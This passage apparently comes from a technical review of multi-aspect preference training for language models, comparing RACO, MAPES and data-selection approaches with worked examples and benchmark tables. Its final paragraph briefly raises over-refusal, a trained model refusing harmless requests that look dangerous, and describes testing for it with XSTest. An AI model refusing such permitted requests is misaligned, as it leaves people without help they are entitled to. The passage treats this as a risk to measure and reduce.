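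In one example, the quality and conciseness gradients each have length 1, their cosine is −0.5, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A small descent step using the weighted sum lowers the quality loss at a rate of 0.7 but raises the conciseness loss at a rate of 0.2. With $c = 0.4$, the correction is a multiple of the conciseness gradient, and adding it makes the step lower both losses, quality at a rate of 0.56 and conciseness at a rate of 0.09.

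Corrections can also go too far towards an aspect that the developer considers minor. RACO therefore caps each aspect's share of the mixture at its weight. If the correction would weight both aspects at 0.5, the cap keeps quality at 0.5 but lowers conciseness to 0.2, so conciseness makes up 29% of the correction instead of half. Chen and colleagues found that this clipping helped most when the weights were very unequal. In the numerical example above, clipping changes nothing because the correction contains only one gradient, which RACO rescales to the same length with or without the cap.

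Like any way of combining gradients, the correction can help both aspects only across different pairs. Chen and colleagues also prove that any point their method converges to is a stationary point of the weighted loss, so training on an ordinary weighted sum could converge to the same point. The correction does change the path training takes, which matters because a language model's loss has many stationary points and training usually stops before reaching one. The proof assumes exact gradients, not the noisy estimates that come from small batches.

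The summarisation experiment tests RACO under heavy conflict. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, people preferred the longer summary, which therefore lost on conciseness. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO improved a Llama 3.1 8B model on both quality and conciseness. A plain weighted sum of the DPO losses improved only quality, as did AMoPO, an earlier method without reward models.

On BeaverTails, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's answers with the same two methods' answers, prioritizing harmlessness. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of the comparisons across four models. When harmlessness had at least half the weight, several win rates were slightly below 50%. The percentages are multiples of 1/166, so each probably comes from 166 judgements and has a standard error of about 4 points.

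These comparisons show that a model can improve on both aspects with conflicting pairs in its training data, but not that the pairs caused the improvement, since every method compared used them. RACO also needs a label for each aspect, memory for several gradients, and a value of $c$ that suits the model. Chen and colleagues used values from 0.4 to 0.8.

### One adapter per aspect

In MAPES, the method behind the gradient comparison on UltraFeedback, Kim and Lee freeze the original model and train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each aspect. Each pair trains only the adapter for the aspect that most favours its winner, so opposite preferences from different aspects don't act on the same weights. The method still discards some data, first dropping the pairs whose winner no aspect favours and then cutting the remaining 36,000 or so to about 22,000 to balance the aspects.

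Within each adapter's data, the weight of a pair depends on its rating gap $g$ on the assigned aspect and on how far that gap exceeds the average gap on the other aspects, written $e$:

$$w = \frac{g}{\bar g}\,\big(1 + \gamma \max(e, 0)\big)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gap and $\gamma$ is a constant. Suppose a pair has a gap of +2 on honesty and gaps of −1, 0 and 0 on the other aspects. Its $e$ is 2.33, so it gets extra weight, although its PD with an honesty label is +1. A pair with a gap of +2 on every aspect has an $e$ of 0 and a PD of −6. So MAPES gives extra weight to the distinctive pairs that PD ranks low, as long as the overall label agrees with the assigned aspect.

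To merge the adapters, Kim and Lee keep the largest 20% of each adapter's changes. For every parameter, they add up the changes to find the dominant sign, then average only the changes with that sign. A change counts up to twice as much if it also points in the direction that improves its own aspect. They then train for one more epoch with a DPO loss and a penalty for moving away from the adapters' combined predictions.

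The table gives average scores on five benchmarks:

| Model | DPO | MODPO | MAPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.10 | 38.96 | 43.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.28 | 42.65 | 49.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.26 | 39.70 | 43.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.86 | 41.10 | 46.20 |

MODPO performed about as well as ordinary DPO for three of the models and worse for the fourth. MAPES outperformed both for all four models, but its gains were uneven across benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly two thirds of its lead over DPO came from HHH-Alignment, which tests honesty and helpfulness. Another quarter came from TruthfulQA, which shares prompts with the training data of every method in the table. Instruction following hardly improved, and for some models it got worse.

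Separating the aspects explains only part of the result. When Kim and Lee trained a single adapter on the same assigned data, the Qwen2.5-7B average was 46.04, about 3 points below the full method but still well above DPO. Merging also lowers performance, and the last epoch is needed to recover it. Without that epoch, the average was 35.70, below the model's 41.18 before any preference training. MAPES takes 15% to 19% more GPU-hours than DPO and needs a rating for every aspect, but it doesn't need reward models.

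A simpler way to keep opposite labels apart is to state in the prompt which preference applies. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, did this for conflicts between people's values, such as seeking or avoiding risk. They trained a model on both sides of each conflict at once and asked it to pick the choice that matched the preference in the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way reached an average accuracy of 85.1% over the two sides, while ordinary fine-tuning on one side gave 85.3% on that side and 35.3% on the other. These are personal preferences, not aspects of quality, but the labels stop contradicting each other for the same reason. But someone has to decide which preference to state when the model is in use.

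### Why both findings can hold

PD selection improved models by removing conflicting pairs, but OGC-DPO got worse when Vu and colleagues removed them. The two methods use the remaining labels differently. After PD selection, plain DPO pools all the labels, so any remaining contradictions still work against each other. OGC-DPO records the aspect of each label, computes one loss per aspect and combines the gradients with RACO's clipped correction. Unlike pooled training, it gives every aspect labelled in a round the same weight, however many labels each has.

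The experiment by Shen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because conflicting pairs made their model worse only under pooled DPO. DFPO on the full data, which keeps those pairs at a lower weight, did nearly as well as training on a selected subset.

The two studies also differ in what the developer can choose. Zhang and colleagues had tens of thousands of labelled pairs, so they could discard 70% and still have plenty of clear examples. Vu and colleagues had 1,800 labels and could use each one where they expected it to matter most. The responses in Vu and colleagues' study came from the model in training, while those in Zhang and colleagues' study came from existing datasets, where a conflict may reflect little more than careless rating.

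To test this directly, a developer could train on PKU-SafeRLHF with and without the conflicting pairs, using both pooled DPO and separate losses on each version, with the same number of labels in every run. If excluding the pairs helps with pooled DPO but hurts with separate losses, the training method explains the difference. If it hurts with both, the type of conflict matters more.

### Conditions for selecting and for keeping

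| | Select by PD | Keep conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of most conflicts | wrong or careless labels | real trade-offs |
| Importance of the aspects | roughly equal | one can override the rest |
| Behaviour in the disputed pairs | agreed pairs teach it too | no other pairs teach it |
| Aspect of each label | not available in training | available in training |
| Training method | pooled DPO | separate losses, outputs or adapters |
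| Supply of labels | plentiful | scarce |

Some conditions may favor keeping conflicting pairs while others favor removing them. For example, a developer may have noisy labels for truthfulness and helpfulness, a small set of reliable refusals, and only ordinary DPO available for training. The developer can then keep the refusals without ranking them by PD, and apply selection to the other aspects and to ordinary requests. Pooled DPO can still use the refusals because the prompts show when harmlessness should determine the preference. For the same reason, the developer should remove any helpfulness labels that reward harmful answers to those prompts, even if their PD is low.

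None of the experiments above tests this mixture. Its main risk is that the model will refuse too much. The developer can check for this with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as those in XSTest, and include fewer refusals in the mixture if the model starts refusing these requests.
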